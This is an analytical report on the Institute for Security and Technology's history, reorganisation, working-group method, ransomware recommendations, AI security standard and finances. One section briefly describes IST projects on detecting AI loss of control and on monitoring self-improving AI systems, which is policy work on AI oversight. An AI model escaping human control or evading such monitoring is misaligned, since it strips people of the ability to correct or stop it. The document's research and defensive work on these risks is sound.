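# The Institute for Security and Technology: strategy, funding and board

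## What the institute is and how it is organised

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is an American nonprofit think tank that works on the security risks of new technology, chiefly artificial intelligence, cyberattacks and nuclear crises. It operates from Oakland, California, and Washington, D.C. Its staff write reports, but much of its effort goes into what it calls convening. IST invites people from technology companies, government and civil society into working groups that meet over months, publishes the recommendations they agree on, and presses officials and companies to adopt them. The best known of these groups, the Ransomware Task Force, published 48 recommendations in 2021. By its own count, IST issued 97 recommendations and held more than 70 working groups, roundtables and workshops in 2025.

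### Origins

IST began as Technology for Global Security, or Tech4GS. In an early appeal on the philanthropy website Giving Compass, Philip Reiner, then its executive director, described it as a start-up nonprofit in Palo Alto that would bridge the divide between the technology industry and government. According to his IST biography, Reiner had worked on defense policy at the Pentagon and then as senior director for South Asia on President Obama's National Security Council staff. In *Key Advisors and Founding Allies*, IST names four more co-founders: Devabhaktuni Srikrishna, founder of the company Tropos Networks; Suzanne Saunders Shaw, a San Francisco television news anchor; Chris Boskin, a magazine publisher; and Peter Carpenter, a businessman and nonprofit leader.

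IST has given several dates for its founding. *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin*, which announced its new name in 2020, dates the founding to four years earlier, in 2016. The *Annual Report 2022* says "seven years ago", which means 2015 counting from the year under review, or 2016 counting from the year of publication. A press release of September 2026 gives 2017.

The earliest date fits the tax returns best. The first return on IST's page at ProPublica, a news organisation that republishes the returns of American charities, covers 2016. Tech4GS took in $55,050 that year, ran a deficit of $29,236 and finished with $23,553. It therefore had about $53,000 when the year began, so somebody was probably raising money for it in 2015. The later date may be when the work became steady, since revenue more than tripled in 2017, to $188,267. IST does not explain the discrepancy.

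The institute changed its name on 30 July 2020 and held an online relaunch on 4 August. The year before, it had asked its contacts in industry, government and civil society what they needed from it. They wanted more places to talk to each other in confidence, experts other than the usual ones, and somebody to see ideas through to implementation. IST presented the relaunch as its response to these requests and organised its work by function. A "Policy Lab" would produce analysis, a "Tech Works" would build prototypes, and a "Network for Global Security" would provide contacts.

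### What the law allows and what the public can see

IST is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a charity under the US tax code. It pays no income tax on its charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it must serve a public purpose and may not enrich the people who run it. It is also absolutely barred from supporting or opposing candidates for office.

The rule on lobbying is looser, and it matters more to IST, which exists to press for recommendations. A charity may try to influence legislation as long as this makes up no "substantial part" of its activities. The law never defines "substantial", so Congress later let charities opt instead for a test based on spending. This allows a charity to spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its charitable budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that and 5% of the remainder, with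 a ceiling of $1 million. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts IST's spending that year at about $5.7 million. If all of that counted towards the charitable budget, IST could spend roughly $434,000 a year on lobbying under the test.

Much of IST's advocacy does not count as lobbying under that test, because it covers only attempts to influence specific legislation. In 2025 IST sent comments on AI risk guidelines to NIST, the federal standards agency, and on a national AI plan to the White House. Such comments to the executive branch generally do not count towards the limit. Neither does research that ends in a recommendation, provided it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own view.

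IST's work on schools comes closer to lobbying. E-Rate is the federal fund that pays for school broadband, and IST wants it to cover cybersecurity as well. IST published opinion pieces, wrote a memo for policymakers and submitted recommendations to a congressional working group, and it reports that Congress is now considering a change to the statute. Urging legislators to pass a particular amendment is lobbying, but giving a committee technical advice that it has requested in writing is not. Whether such work counts as lobbying therefore depends largely on what IST asked legislators to do and what they had requested from it. A charity can do a lot of persuading without coming near its lobbying limit.

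The main public check on all this is Form 990, the yearly return that charities file with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It shows a charity's income, spending, assets and debts, the grants it makes, the names of its directors, and the pay of its officers and best-paid staff. A charity that lobbies must also report what it spent on lobbying. Organisations with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter version, as Tech4GS did for 2016 and 2017. According to the profile of IST on Cause IQ, a commercial digest of tax filings, the IRS received the returns for 2021, 2022 and 2023 on 15 November of the following year, more than ten months after the books closed. The newest return on ProPublica's page covers 2024. IST's annual report covers 2025, but IST published the figures before its audit.

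Form 990 also leaves out who gave the money, which is what many readers would most like to know. A charity must identify its larger donors to the IRS, but it may remove their names and addresses from the public copy. Some gifts can still be traced because private foundations must list every grant on their own returns. A digest such as Cause IQ can therefore show $1 million going to IST from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Companies, individuals and foreign governments file no equivalent. IST voluntarily publishes a list of supporters. Its 2025 list has 27 names and no amounts, and in a note above it IST thanks a number of donors who chose to stay anonymous. Form 990 also doesn't list the members of a charity's working groups, who for IST are at least as interesting as its board.

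### Three accounting terms

A *restricted grant* is money that a charity may spend only on the project or in the period the giver names, even when the charity is short of cash. *Net assets* are what a charity owns minus what it owes, and they include restricted money it has not yet spent.

IST had net assets of $4.4 million at the end of 2024, but that figure alone does not show how much it could have spent as it liked. Under American accounting rules, a grant promised without conditions counts as revenue in full in the year it is promised, even if it is meant for a project lasting several years. Suppose a charity starts the year with $100,000 and no debts, and a foundation promises it $300,000, without conditions, for a three-year study. If the study costs $100,000 a year and the charity otherwise breaks even, it ends the first year with a surplus of $200,000 and net assets of $300,000,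 of which it can freely use only the original $100,000. It then reports a loss of $100,000 in each of the next two years, although nothing has gone wrong.

*Fiscal sponsorship* is an arrangement in which a charity receives money for a project that has no tax status of its own and passes it on, often for a fee. If a small charity collects $50,000 for volunteers who repair school computers, its income and spending both rise by $50,000, even though its own work doesn't change.

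IST's 2022 report attributes $1,132,738 of income, almost a quarter of the total, and $657,738 of spending to fiscal sponsorship. Cause IQ's digest lists a transfer of exactly $657,738 to a group called the Ukraine Defense Fund. Measuring the growth of IST's own programs requires subtracting the sponsorship amounts. Fiscal sponsorship income and spending were both zero in 2025.

### From three pillars to two centers

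By 2022 IST had dropped the division by function and grouped its projects under three themes it called pillars. *Future of Digital Security* held the Ransomware Task Force and related work on cybercrime. *Geopolitics of Technology* covered Russian disinformation in Ukraine, the effect of digital media on democracy, and industrial competition with China. *Innovation and Catastrophic Risk* covered nuclear weapons and AI. The pillars lasted about four years, though IST's website index still listed them in mid-2026.

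On 10 September 2026 IST announced two centers in their place. The Center for Advancing Cybersecurity aims to change the incentives that leave technology easy to attack. Its president is Nicholas Leiserson, who worked for the former congressman Jim Langevin and later in the White House cyber director's office. The Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability aims to keep new technology from making war between major powers more likely. It is named after William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and George Shultz, a former secretary of state, who both campaigned against nuclear danger in later life. Its president is Steve Kelly, formerly of the FBI and the National Security Council. Artificial intelligence is a separate, third portfolio.

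Reiner remains chief executive. Megan Stifel, for years the chief strategy officer, became chief operating officer, responsible for keeping the parts of the organisation aligned. Both center presidents also came from inside the institute. Kelly had been chief trust officer, and Leiserson had been senior vice president for policy. The reorganisation gave existing managers larger and clearer jobs without bringing in new leaders.

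The table shows where the main projects of 2022 are now placed, based on the September announcement and the December 2026 project menu on IST's website, as seen on the page *Giving Tuesday 2026* (2026).

| Work under way in 2022 | Pillar in 2022 | Place in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware Task Force | Future of Digital Security | Center for Advancing Cybersecurity |
| CATALINK, a design for a crisis hotline between nuclear powers | Innovation and Catastrophic Risk | Perry-Shultz Center |
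| AI in nuclear command | Innovation and Catastrophic Risk | Perry-Shultz Center |
| Strategic Balancing Initiative, on competition with China | Geopolitics of Technology | Perry-Shultz Center |
| Digital Cognition and Democracy Initiative | Geopolitics of Technology | Not in the menu |

IST has dropped its geopolitics pillar. The pillar's China work moved to the Perry-Shultz Center, while disinformation and democracy no longer appear among the projects IST puts forward. Responsibility for the work is also clearer. IST created the pillars to "conceptualize and guide" a growing list of projects, so they were closer to headings than to departments. Each center has a president and a staff, so a funder or an official who wants to talk about cybersecurity now knows whom to contact. The announcement does not make either center a separate legal body, so one board still oversees all of IST's work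 and one Form 990 still covers it.

AI now has its own portfolio, separate from nuclear risk, but IST announced neither a center nor a president for it. Some of the work in which AI matters most belongs to other centers. Kelly's center covers AI in nuclear command, and Leiserson's has the Fragile Foundations Sprint, a project on the threat that AI systems pose to the computers that run physical equipment such as water pumps. The AI portfolio is therefore a poor guide to how much of IST's effort goes into AI.

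### The work on AI

One strand of IST's work concerns loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. IST is drawing up a list of indications and warnings, a method intelligence agencies use to spot an attack in preparation, so that developers and governments might notice a loss of control early. In April 2025 it also ran a crisis exercise in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory and had to decide what to do.

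A newer project, the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, deals with AI systems that improve themselves or design more capable successors. IST started it in August 2026 with an $875,000 grant, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Krystal Jackson, IST's director for AI security research, leads the project. It is meant to identify the thresholds at which such systems become dangerous, to work out how developers should monitor them and whom they should alert, and to write guidance with developers and government safety bodies on managing the risk.

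IST also studies the enforcement of American export controls on AI chips, and the problems that can arise when many AI systems interact (multi-agent risk). It incubated the SL5 Task Force, which works on protecting AI models from theft by the most capable states. IST and the Future of Life Institute surveyed national security practitioners on their views of AI. In October 2026, Verman and Karlen reported on a meeting IST convened to discuss the results.

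IST's nuclear work is its oldest. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems connect nuclear weapons to the people who can authorise their use. IST studies what happens when states add modern AI to the parts of NC3 that warn of an attack, advise leaders on a response or adjust targets as conditions change. AI specialists and nuclear strategists met at a workshop in April 2025 to discuss these questions. Working groups followed, and their members included a former head of US Strategic Command. IST also trains mid-career officials and analysts in the subject through the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator. In December 2026 it invited applications for the 2027 course, with a deadline of 8 January.

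## How working groups produce recommendations, and what came of them

The *2024 Annual Report* of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) describes a four-step theory of change, an account of how IST's activities are supposed to lead to results. IST anticipates a threat, builds a network of people who understand it, creates a common understanding among them, and turns their findings into action.

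### The four steps

IST's staff usually start the process by looking for a danger that IST is well placed to address and opening a project on it. In 2024, for example, they opened UnDisruptable27, which deals with cyberattacks on water supplies and hospitals. Sometimes outsiders choose the problem. In 2023 a working group named six risks from AI, and IST took up two of them the following year: malicious use and AI companies' failure to comply with rules. IST is unlikely to open a project on a threat that interests neither its staff nor the people they already know.

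IST then recruits participants, and its choice of whom to ask can determine much of what it recommends. For a study of AI in cybersecurity, it surveyed established companies, start-ups, consultancies and threat researchers, and drew seven recommendations largely from their answers. Afterwards it asked people from government, civil society and industry for comments. The people surveyed knew the tools, but many of them also sell security products or advice, and one of the recommendations was to build AI into security operations.

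The third step takes place in meetings. In 2024 IST brought 26 experts together six times to discuss how generative AI might affect people's thinking and their trust in one another. The group included a pediatrician, AI researchers, professors of bioethics and staff of the US aid agency. IST asked them which problems needed several disciplines at once, rather than giving them a list of questions. They settled on four, which the staff developed into a final report. At this stage, a group looking for agreement may drop whatever its members dispute, even though those may be the points a government most needs advice on.

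Finally, IST publishes recommendations, tracks them and helps to carry them out. Some are very specific. For example, a project on competition with China proposed a narrow increase in subsidies for bio-based fuel, which Congress would attach as an amendment to a must-pass bill. The recommendations aren't binding, so IST depends on persuasion and on members who return to their agencies and companies and argue for them.

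### The Ransomware Task Force

Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them. In early 2021 IST gathered more than 60 volunteers to work on the problem for three months. They were organised into four working groups, three special project teams and several smaller groups on subjects such as insurance and cryptocurrency. Their report, *Combating Ransomware* (2021), contains 48 recommendations under four goals: deter attacks, disrupt the criminals' business, help organisations prepare, and help victims respond.

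The members came from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, many security companies, insurers, the FBI, the US Secret Service, and the British and Canadian police. The published list also includes a county official and a group that works on school security. It includes no hospitals, although the report calls them a favorite target.

Most recommendations came with a lead organisation and a deadline. For example, the White House was to set up an interagency working group immediately, and the United States was to form an international coalition within three to six months. It is easier to check whether a coalition exists than whether anyone has followed advice to "strengthen cooperation".

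The task force could not agree on the most contentious question, whether governments should ban ransom payments. Every working group had raised it. Supporters of a ban argued that criminals who cannot get paid will turn to something else. Opponents expected criminals to test the ban first by attacking hospitals and local governments that could not hold out, and expected some victims to pay in secret. James Shank, who organised one of the research groups, told SC Magazine (*Ransomware task force releases long awaited recommendations*) that members had also weighed whether a ban would hurt victims more than paying would. The task force therefore took no position in its report, but advised any government that wanted a ban to allow time for it, phase it in and support victims.

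Three years later, the eight co-chairs did take a position. In *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments*, Daniel, Davis and colleagues (2024) argued that a ban under current conditions would probably worsen the harm, and listed 16 milestones for governments to pursue first. They said the memo gave their own views, not necessarily those of their employers or the task force. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, nonetheless reported that the task force was discouraging a ban.

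IST continued the project after 2021 with groups on insurance, cryptocurrency, notifying victims and international work. One group wrote the *Blueprint for Ransomware Defense*, a set of 40 basic safeguards for small and medium-sized businesses. In 2023 IST tested the blueprint on claims data from Resilience, a cyber insurer. It matched the point of failure in each attack to a safeguard, where one applied, and concluded that the safeguards would have stopped at least 68% of the attacks. This is better evidence than most think tanks have for their advice, but it comes from one insurer's customers, assumes that businesses apply the safeguards properly, and doesn't show how many have applied them.

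### Scoring the recommendations

IST has repeatedly scored the 48 recommendations, putting each in one of three classes. The table combines the scores from IST's 2022 report, *Annual Report 2023* and *Doubling Down* (2024), and from the latest assessment, by Stifel in *The Ransomware Task Force Report at Five Years* (2026).

| Assessment | Significant action | Preliminary action | No known action |
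|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 18 | 25 | 5 |
| May 2023 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| April 2024 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| April 2026 | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The 92% figure in IST's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 combines the first two classes, which hold 44 of the 48 recommendations. In 2022 IST called the top class "tangible" action, so the change of label may explain some of the increase in that class from 18 to 24 recommendations.

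The totals have not changed since May 2023, although Stifel describes progress as significant but slower. Two recommendations rose to the top class between April 2024 and April 2026, one because insurers now pool data on claims and the other because governments regularly use their maps of the criminal ecosystem to plan takedowns and sanctions. Two others fell back, the first reversals IST has recorded, because Congress let funding lapse for a program of cybersecurity grants to state and local governments and a network for sharing reports of ransomware incidents became defunct.

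The score measures whether governments and companies have begun to do what the task force advised. IST oversaw the writing of the advice, decides what counts as action, and quotes the result to its donors. Stifel's 2026 chart does not define "significant" or "preliminary" and gives reasons only for the four recommendations that changed class.

The "preliminary action" category is broad enough to include a recommendation whose main result is gone. The recommendation was to establish a Ransomware Incident Response Network, which IST listed among its own lines of work in 2022. The network no longer exists, but the recommendation still counts in this category and so towards the 92%. Stifel's reason for counting it is that American and European officials have an initiative to compare their rules on incident reporting. IST has at times been much stricter. In its notice for an event in May 2025,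 IST wrote that half of the recommendations had seen progress "but the others have not", which describes the same facts but counts the 20 preliminary cases as having seen no progress.

A recommendation may change little even when a government adopts it in full. The task force asked for a joint federal ransomware task force, and Congress mandated one. IST reported in *Doubling Down* that companies found the federal body's role ill-defined and that its contact with them had fallen off since the autumn of 2023. Congress also created a $100 million fund for responding to major cyber incidents, but by April 2024 no official had declared such an incident, so the money had probably gone unused. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks and ransom payments, but Stifel told Congress that more than four years after the law passed, the government had not issued the final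 rule that would put it into effect.

### What happened to ransomware

Reported attacks increased as the scores rose. According to FBI figures in *Doubling Down*, reported ransomware incidents grew by 18% from 2022 to 2023, and reports from critical infrastructure organisations grew by 37%, from 870 to 1,193. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments exceeded $1 billion for the first time in 2023. IST's map of incidents worldwide showed a 73% increase in attacks that year. In *The Ransomware Task Force report five years later*, the newsletter writer solomonh cites coverage of IST's 2026 anniversary panel that put reported incidents at about 3,000 in 2022 and 8,000 in 2025.

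Counts like these are unreliable because many victims never report an attack. When the organisers of an IST event in May 2023 asked whether attacks were rising or falling, an FBI section chief answered "in between", according to Tech Newsday's *Ransomware task force report two years later*. IST has pointed out that a rise in reports may partly mean that victims have become more open, and has conceded that it is nearly impossible to draw accurate conclusions without a solid baseline. That caution applies to reported declines as well as increases.

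The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Ransomware Task Force at 5 Years* (2026) cites a figure from the incident response company Coveware that only about 25% of American victims now pay, and attributes the fall partly to better backups. The payment rate alone doesn't show whether criminals are earning less, because the number of victims has grown. If 25% of the 8,000 victims in 2025 paid, that makes 2,000 payments, as many as if two-thirds of the 3,000 victims in 2022 had paid. This is only an illustration, since the payment rate and the victim counts may not cover the same victims.

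Stifel (2026), in *Online Scams, Crypto Fraud, and Digital Extortion*, told a House committee that the threat ransomware poses to national security had decreased over the five years, though at the anniversary panel she said the risk was far from solved. The decrease is compatible with the rising counts because many victims, the panel heard, are now small firms. An attack on a dental practice is a crime that harms the dentist, but it does not threaten national security as the Colonial Pipeline attack did in May 2021, when it stopped fuel from reaching the East Coast.

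In 2021 the task force forecast that attacks could decline within a year if governments and companies carried out the whole framework. They never did, so the rise in attacks does not refute the forecast, and the project's underlying claim that the 48 measures would work together remains untested.

### The same method applied to AI

The SL5 Task Force is the closest thing IST has to a second Ransomware Task Force. It builds on a study by the research organisation RAND, which set out five levels of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded that no organisation could reach this level with existing tools. IST set up the task force to work out what would have to change.

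*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists the project's own four steps: convene the participants, map the threat, compare the best current security with what Level 5 requires, and build prototypes to close the gap. In an executive track, decision-makers from AI laboratories, data center operators and chip suppliers join national security officials to look for obstacles. In a technical track, engineers and researchers work in groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. IST first reported about 50 participants, and by the end of 2025 it reported more than 100.

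The task force's stated aim is to enable American laboratories to activate Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. By the end of 2025 it had a draft standard, version 0.1, with 43 controls in 10 families, written as an addition to the federal standards agency's catalogue of security controls. The draft therefore concentrates on investments with long lead times, which laboratories would have to begin now to keep the option open for 2028 or 2029. The task force also proposed clearance levels for laboratory staff and released some open-source tools. The plan had included working prototypes of new security measures, but IST's 2025 report does not mention any.

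The standard came out in May 2026 as a paper, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). All six authors, including Reiner, belong to the team that IST lists for the task force. So the laboratories took part in the process but have not put their names to the standard, and IST's annual report does not name any laboratory that has committed to it. The ransomware report was at a similar stage in April 2021, but most of its recommendations were for governments, whereas the companies that took part in the SL5 process would have to pay to implement the standard.

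The AI Risk Reduction Initiative is more loosely organized. In 2025 it brought more than 30 people from laboratories, government agencies and research institutions into working groups. For its compliance work, it first studied how companies in other industries had broken rules or let procedures fail, then in March 2025 proposed safeguards for each stage of an AI system's life. It also ran two crisis exercises, including the one on a possible loss of control.

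Reiner's letter in the 2025 report describes an exercise in the Rocky Mountains that July, where people from AI laboratories sat opposite former senior officials while IST's staff kept adding complications and AI tools. The industry side expected the officials to know how to use the tools and move decisively. The officials replied that industry had the expertise and that they did not trust the tools. Reiner wondered afterwards whether the exercise had failed. It seems to have been worthwhile, though, because it showed that each side was waiting for the other, which a survey would probably have taken longer to find.

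### Did IST cause any of it?

The fact that a government did what IST advised does not prove that IST influenced it. The Ransomware Task Force called for an international coalition in April 2021, and later that year the White House launched the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which now has some 70 members. IST counts this as direct impact. But the attack on Colonial Pipeline came days after the report and would have made ransomware a White House concern even without it. The task force's members also included the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, so some recommendations may have recorded what officials already wanted to do. That would still be useful, since a public report with Microsoft's name in it can help an official win an internal argument, but it is a different kind of influence from supplying the idea.

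IST's own wording about the federal response fund varies. In *The Ransomware Task Force at 5 Years*, Stifel calls the fund "consistent with" the recommendations, which is easy to verify. In the excerpt from her testimony that same month, she says Congress authorised it "in response to" them, a claim that would need evidence from the people who drafted the law.

The best outside confirmation of this work is a White House fact sheet of 1 November 2023, which IST links to in its report for that year. According to the fact sheet, the United States and Spain had worked with IST on case studies of how partnerships between governments and companies can fight ransomware. Spain was also among IST's supporters that year. The fact sheet does not show that any government changed a policy because of the case studies.

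IST's claims about AI are less well supported. In its 2024 report, IST wrote that Anthropic, the AI company, had published a tracker of its voluntary commitments, and that an unnamed Anthropic representative called the transparency efforts behind it "partially inspired" by IST's work on compliance. A year later, IST wrote that Anthropic had launched the tracker "inspired by IST's work", dropping both the word "partially" and the mention of the representative. Neither version includes a statement from Anthropic. The tracker reports on promises Anthropic had already made, so the company had its own reasons to publish one.

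IST also reports that South Korea's AI safety institute is using its frameworks to map AI risks. As support, it links to its own announcement of a partnership between the two organisations. The partnership makes the claim plausible, but confirmation would have to come from the Korean side. Both claims are best read as signs that people in the field know IST's work, not yet as evidence that it changed what they did.

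### Closed doors and mixed company

IST holds some of its meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The argument for the rule is that it lets people speak candidly, since a company will not describe its security failures on the record and an official will not criticise a colleague's program. IST learned from companies that the federal ransomware task force had lost touch with industry. Mixed groups also have facts that outsiders lack, such as insurers' claims data or an engineer's knowledge of how a laboratory is actually wired.

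The drawback is that readers cannot check much of what the groups recommend. They see a recommendation without the objections to it, and cannot tell whether most members supported it or only a few who cared about it. *Combating Ransomware* lists the group's members, which helps, but IST adds that a given recommendation may not reflect every participant's views. A short account of who disagreed about what, without names, would tell readers much more while keeping the discussions candid. The report's two pages on the payment ban come close to this and are among its most informative.

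Who gets invited is a more serious worry, because members tend to have a stake in the outcome. One co-chair of the ransomware group worked for a large security company and another for an insurer when they signed the memo against an early ban. A ban would force insurers to rewrite their policies, as the memo notes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ransomware Task Force (RTF)* page lists nine members of the steering committee that oversees the project. Eight come from companies or a law firm, including Google, Microsoft, Mastercard and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and one comes from a university.

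IST answers that real change requires industry to take part, since companies run most of the systems in question. The 2021 report also gives some reason to doubt that companies simply wrote their own wishes into it. It calls for closer regulation of cryptocurrency businesses, mandatory reporting of ransom payments and minimum security standards for companies that manage other firms' computers. Outsiders can also assess the reasons given against a ban on payments. For instance, the co-chairs point out that attacks have not clearly declined where governments have barred themselves from paying. An interest in the outcome does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want hospitals and schools to take part too, as they would be harmed if the argument is mistaken.

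### Meetings and recommendations as numbers

According to its annual reports, IST held 83 convenings in 2023 and 65 in 2024, and issued 95 recommendations in 2024 and 97 in 2025. These numbers show that the staff are busy, but they are little guide to results and not very good measures of activity either. The 2023 count treats both a single working group meeting and a large task force as one convening, so a project that meets six times counts for more than one that finishes its work in two meetings.

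IST also uses the term "recommendation" loosely. Its 2024 report describes the generative AI group's output as 27 "areas of exploration" in one place and 27 "specific, actionable recommendations" in another. If that year's total of 95 recommendations includes these 27, more than a quarter of it may be topics for further research.

The Ransomware Task Force remains the exception because IST reviewed the group's 48 recommendations year after year and published the results, even when they were unflattering. IST issued a total of 192 recommendations in 2024 and 2025, but its annual reports for those years don't include a similar score for them.

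## Who pays, how much, and with what strings

Gifts and grants made up 91% of IST's revenue in 2024 and at least 97% in every earlier year. IST earns very little from fees, so how much it can do, and on which subjects, depends on what a fairly small number of donors want to support.

### Ten years of accounts

The figures for 2016 to 2024 come from the tax returns on ProPublica's page. Those for 2025 come from IST's 2025 annual report and are unaudited.

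| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $55,050 | $84,286 | −$29,236 | $23,553 |
| 2017 | $188,267 | $126,362 | $61,905 | $85,457 |
| 2018 | $386,886 | $245,751 | $141,135 | $226,592 |
| 2019 | $484,328 | $411,304 | $73,024 | $347,183 |
| 2020 | $691,948 | $538,617 | $153,331 | $500,514 |
| 2021 | $1,457,910 | $969,109 | $488,801 | $989,315 |
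| 2022 | $4,408,210 | $2,667,709 | $1,740,501 | $2,917,316 |
| 2023 | $4,788,129 | $2,449,158 | $2,338,971 | $5,270,157 |
| 2024 | $3,587,978 | $4,436,894 | −$848,916 | $4,407,372 |
| 2025 (unaudited) | $9,681,574 | $5,684,776 | $3,996,798 | Not stated |

IST's revenue in 2025 was 14 times its revenue in 2020. If the audit confirms the 2025 surplus, IST ended that year with net assets of about $8.4 million. On its usual timetable, IST would have filed its 2025 return in mid-November 2026, but returns can take months to reach public databases. The audit should eventually appear on IST's donation page, *The Challenge*, which has a place for each year's financial statements.

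Spending is a better guide to IST's growth than revenue, which fluctuates. Excluding money it passed on to other groups, IST spent about $2.0 million in 2022, $2.4 million in 2023, $4.0 million in 2024 and $5.7 million in 2025. Much of the increase went on staff. Salaries below executive level rose from $722,157 in 2022 to $1,807,154 in 2024.

Administrative costs have been more erratic. IST reports that they were $700,212 in 2023, $530,882 in 2024 and $1,117,396 in 2025, when they made up a fifth of all spending. Project grants often don't cover the full cost of the extra managers and accountants a growing organisation needs, so unrestricted money is worth more to IST than its share of the budget suggests.

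### Why 2023 looks rich and 2024 poor

IST's accounts show a surplus of $2.3 million in 2023 and a deficit of $849,000 in 2024. Much of the difference comes from the timing of two $1 million gifts.

One gift, meant for work in 2024, arrived in late December 2023. IST's 2024 annual report leaves it out of that year's revenue, in line with American accounting rules, and doesn't name the donor. IST therefore recorded the income in 2023 and the spending in 2024. Counting the gift in 2024 instead would cut the 2023 surplus to $1,338,971 and turn the 2024 loss into a surplus of $151,084. Net assets at the end of 2024 would be the same, since IST had received the money by then.

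The other gift came from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a California charity. Hewlett's grant record dates it to 5 April 2023, with a term of 24 months. If the grant carried no conditions, IST had to count all of it in 2023, although roughly $625,000 was for work in 2024 and 2025. Spreading the grant evenly over its term, on top of the first adjustment, leaves surpluses of about $714,000 in 2023 and $651,000 in 2024. This is only an illustration, because IST surely had other multi-year grants, but it suggests that IST was in similar financial health in both years.

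The 2025 surplus should be read with the same caution. That June, Craigslist founder Craig Newmark announced $3.2 million over two years for UnDisruptable27, IST's project on protecting water supplies and hospitals. If IST counted the whole donation in 2025, it made up a third of that year's revenue. IST could then report a loss in 2026 or 2027 just from spending the money as planned.

### Two sets of figures for 2024

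IST's annual report and its tax return give different totals for 2024.

| 2024 | Annual report | Tax return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,702,639 | $3,587,978 | $114,661 |
| Expenses | $4,565,424 | $4,436,894 | $128,530 |
| Deficit | $862,785 | $848,916 | $13,869 |

The difference in expenses equals the value of the services donated to IST that year. If a law firm does $10,000 of free work for a charity, the charity's accounts show $10,000 of income and $10,000 of cost, but its Form 990 leaves out both.

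Donated services should also make revenue $128,530 higher in the annual report than on the tax return, but the difference is $13,869 smaller because the tax return includes that much more investment income. IST probably sold an investment in 2024 that had risen in value in 2023. The gain would then appear in the accounts for 2023, when the price rose, but on the tax return for 2024, when IST sold. The 2023 return supports this, since net assets grew that year by $13,870 more than the surplus. The deficit in the annual report matches the fall in net assets to the dollar.

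IST's 2022 annual report gives revenue $187,500 higher than its tax return does. Net assets also grew that year by $187,500 more than the surplus on the return. The same money evidently explains both differences, perhaps as a correction to an earlier year.

For 2023, IST's tax return shows $888,387 (23%) more revenue than its annual report, and the December gift probably explains most of the difference. The return also shows $220,061 less in expenses. That is within a dollar of the annual report's "contributed income" line, so the line may consist of donated services. IST published its 2023 figures before the audit, as it did for 2025, so the 2025 totals could change by a similar amount.

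### Money for other groups

In 2022 IST took in $1,132,738 as a fiscal sponsor and passed on $657,738. It doesn't name the recipient in its accounts for that year.

That left exactly $475,000. IST listed no sponsorship spending in 2023, then listed $455,000 in 2024, with no sponsorship income that year. The simplest explanation is that IST held the leftover money through 2023 and then paid out all but $20,000. But IST doesn't name a recipient in its 2024 accounts either, so the link between the two payments is an inference. If the recipients were American, the grants schedules in the full tax returns for both years should settle it.

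If the inference is right, $475,000 of IST's 2022 surplus was money it was holding for someone else, and passing that money on caused more than half of its 2024 deficit. The deficit would then overstate how much IST's own programs lost that year.

### From Hewlett to the funders of AI work

The table lists the grants for which IST or the funder has published an amount.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
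|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Foundation | $100,000 | April 2017 | Coalition against denial-of-service attacks |
| Hewlett Foundation | $200,000 | June 2018 | The same, for 24 months |
| Hewlett Foundation | $1,000,000 | 2022 | Ransomware Task Force |
| Craig Newmark Philanthropies | $2,000,000 | 2022, to run through 2024 | Ransomware and information security policy |
| Hewlett Foundation | $1,000,000 | April 2023 | General support for cyber work, for 24 months |
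| Open Philanthropy | $240,597 | By August 2025 | Export controls on AI chips |
| Craig Newmark Philanthropies | $3,200,000 | June 2025 | UnDisruptable27, for two years |

Hewlett was a major funder of IST in its early years. Its grants of April 2017 and June 2018 paid for work on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. If IST counted each grant in full in the year it was awarded, Hewlett supplied just over half of IST's revenue in both years. In February 2020 Hewlett gave general support at what it called "a critical juncture in the growth of the organization". It also paid for a strategic plan and for carrying out the Ransomware Task Force's strategy.

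Hewlett closed its Cyber Initiative, which had provided this funding, in 2023. Its last listed $1 million grant ran until April 2025, which probably explains why Hewlett still appears among IST's supporters for that year. So IST had about two years to replace the funding.

Newmark had already become the larger donor. Grantable, a company that compiles grants from tax filings, counts $8.9 million in grants to IST between 2020 and 2024, including $3.7 million from Newmark's foundation. IST's annual reports specify only $2 million of the foundation's giving, so the $3.7 million figure depends on Grantable's count. That figure is 42% of the grants Grantable traced, but only about 26% of the $14.4 million in contributions that IST reported on its tax returns for those years. The roughly $5.5 million that Grantable did not trace probably includes gifts from companies, governments and individuals,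 which do not appear on foundations' tax returns.

A newer group of funders cares mainly about the dangers of advanced AI. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving (known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy), financed largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's grants list includes the $240,597 for the export control project, and under its new name it supported the SL5 Task Force. The Future of Life Institute backed the AI Risk Barometer, IST's survey of national security practitioners, and is IST's partner on the self-improving AI initiative that began with an $875,000 grant in 2026. IST's 2025 list also includes Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and Founders Pledge, a group of entrepreneurs who promise part of their proceeds to charity. IST doesn't state how much either gave or for which project.

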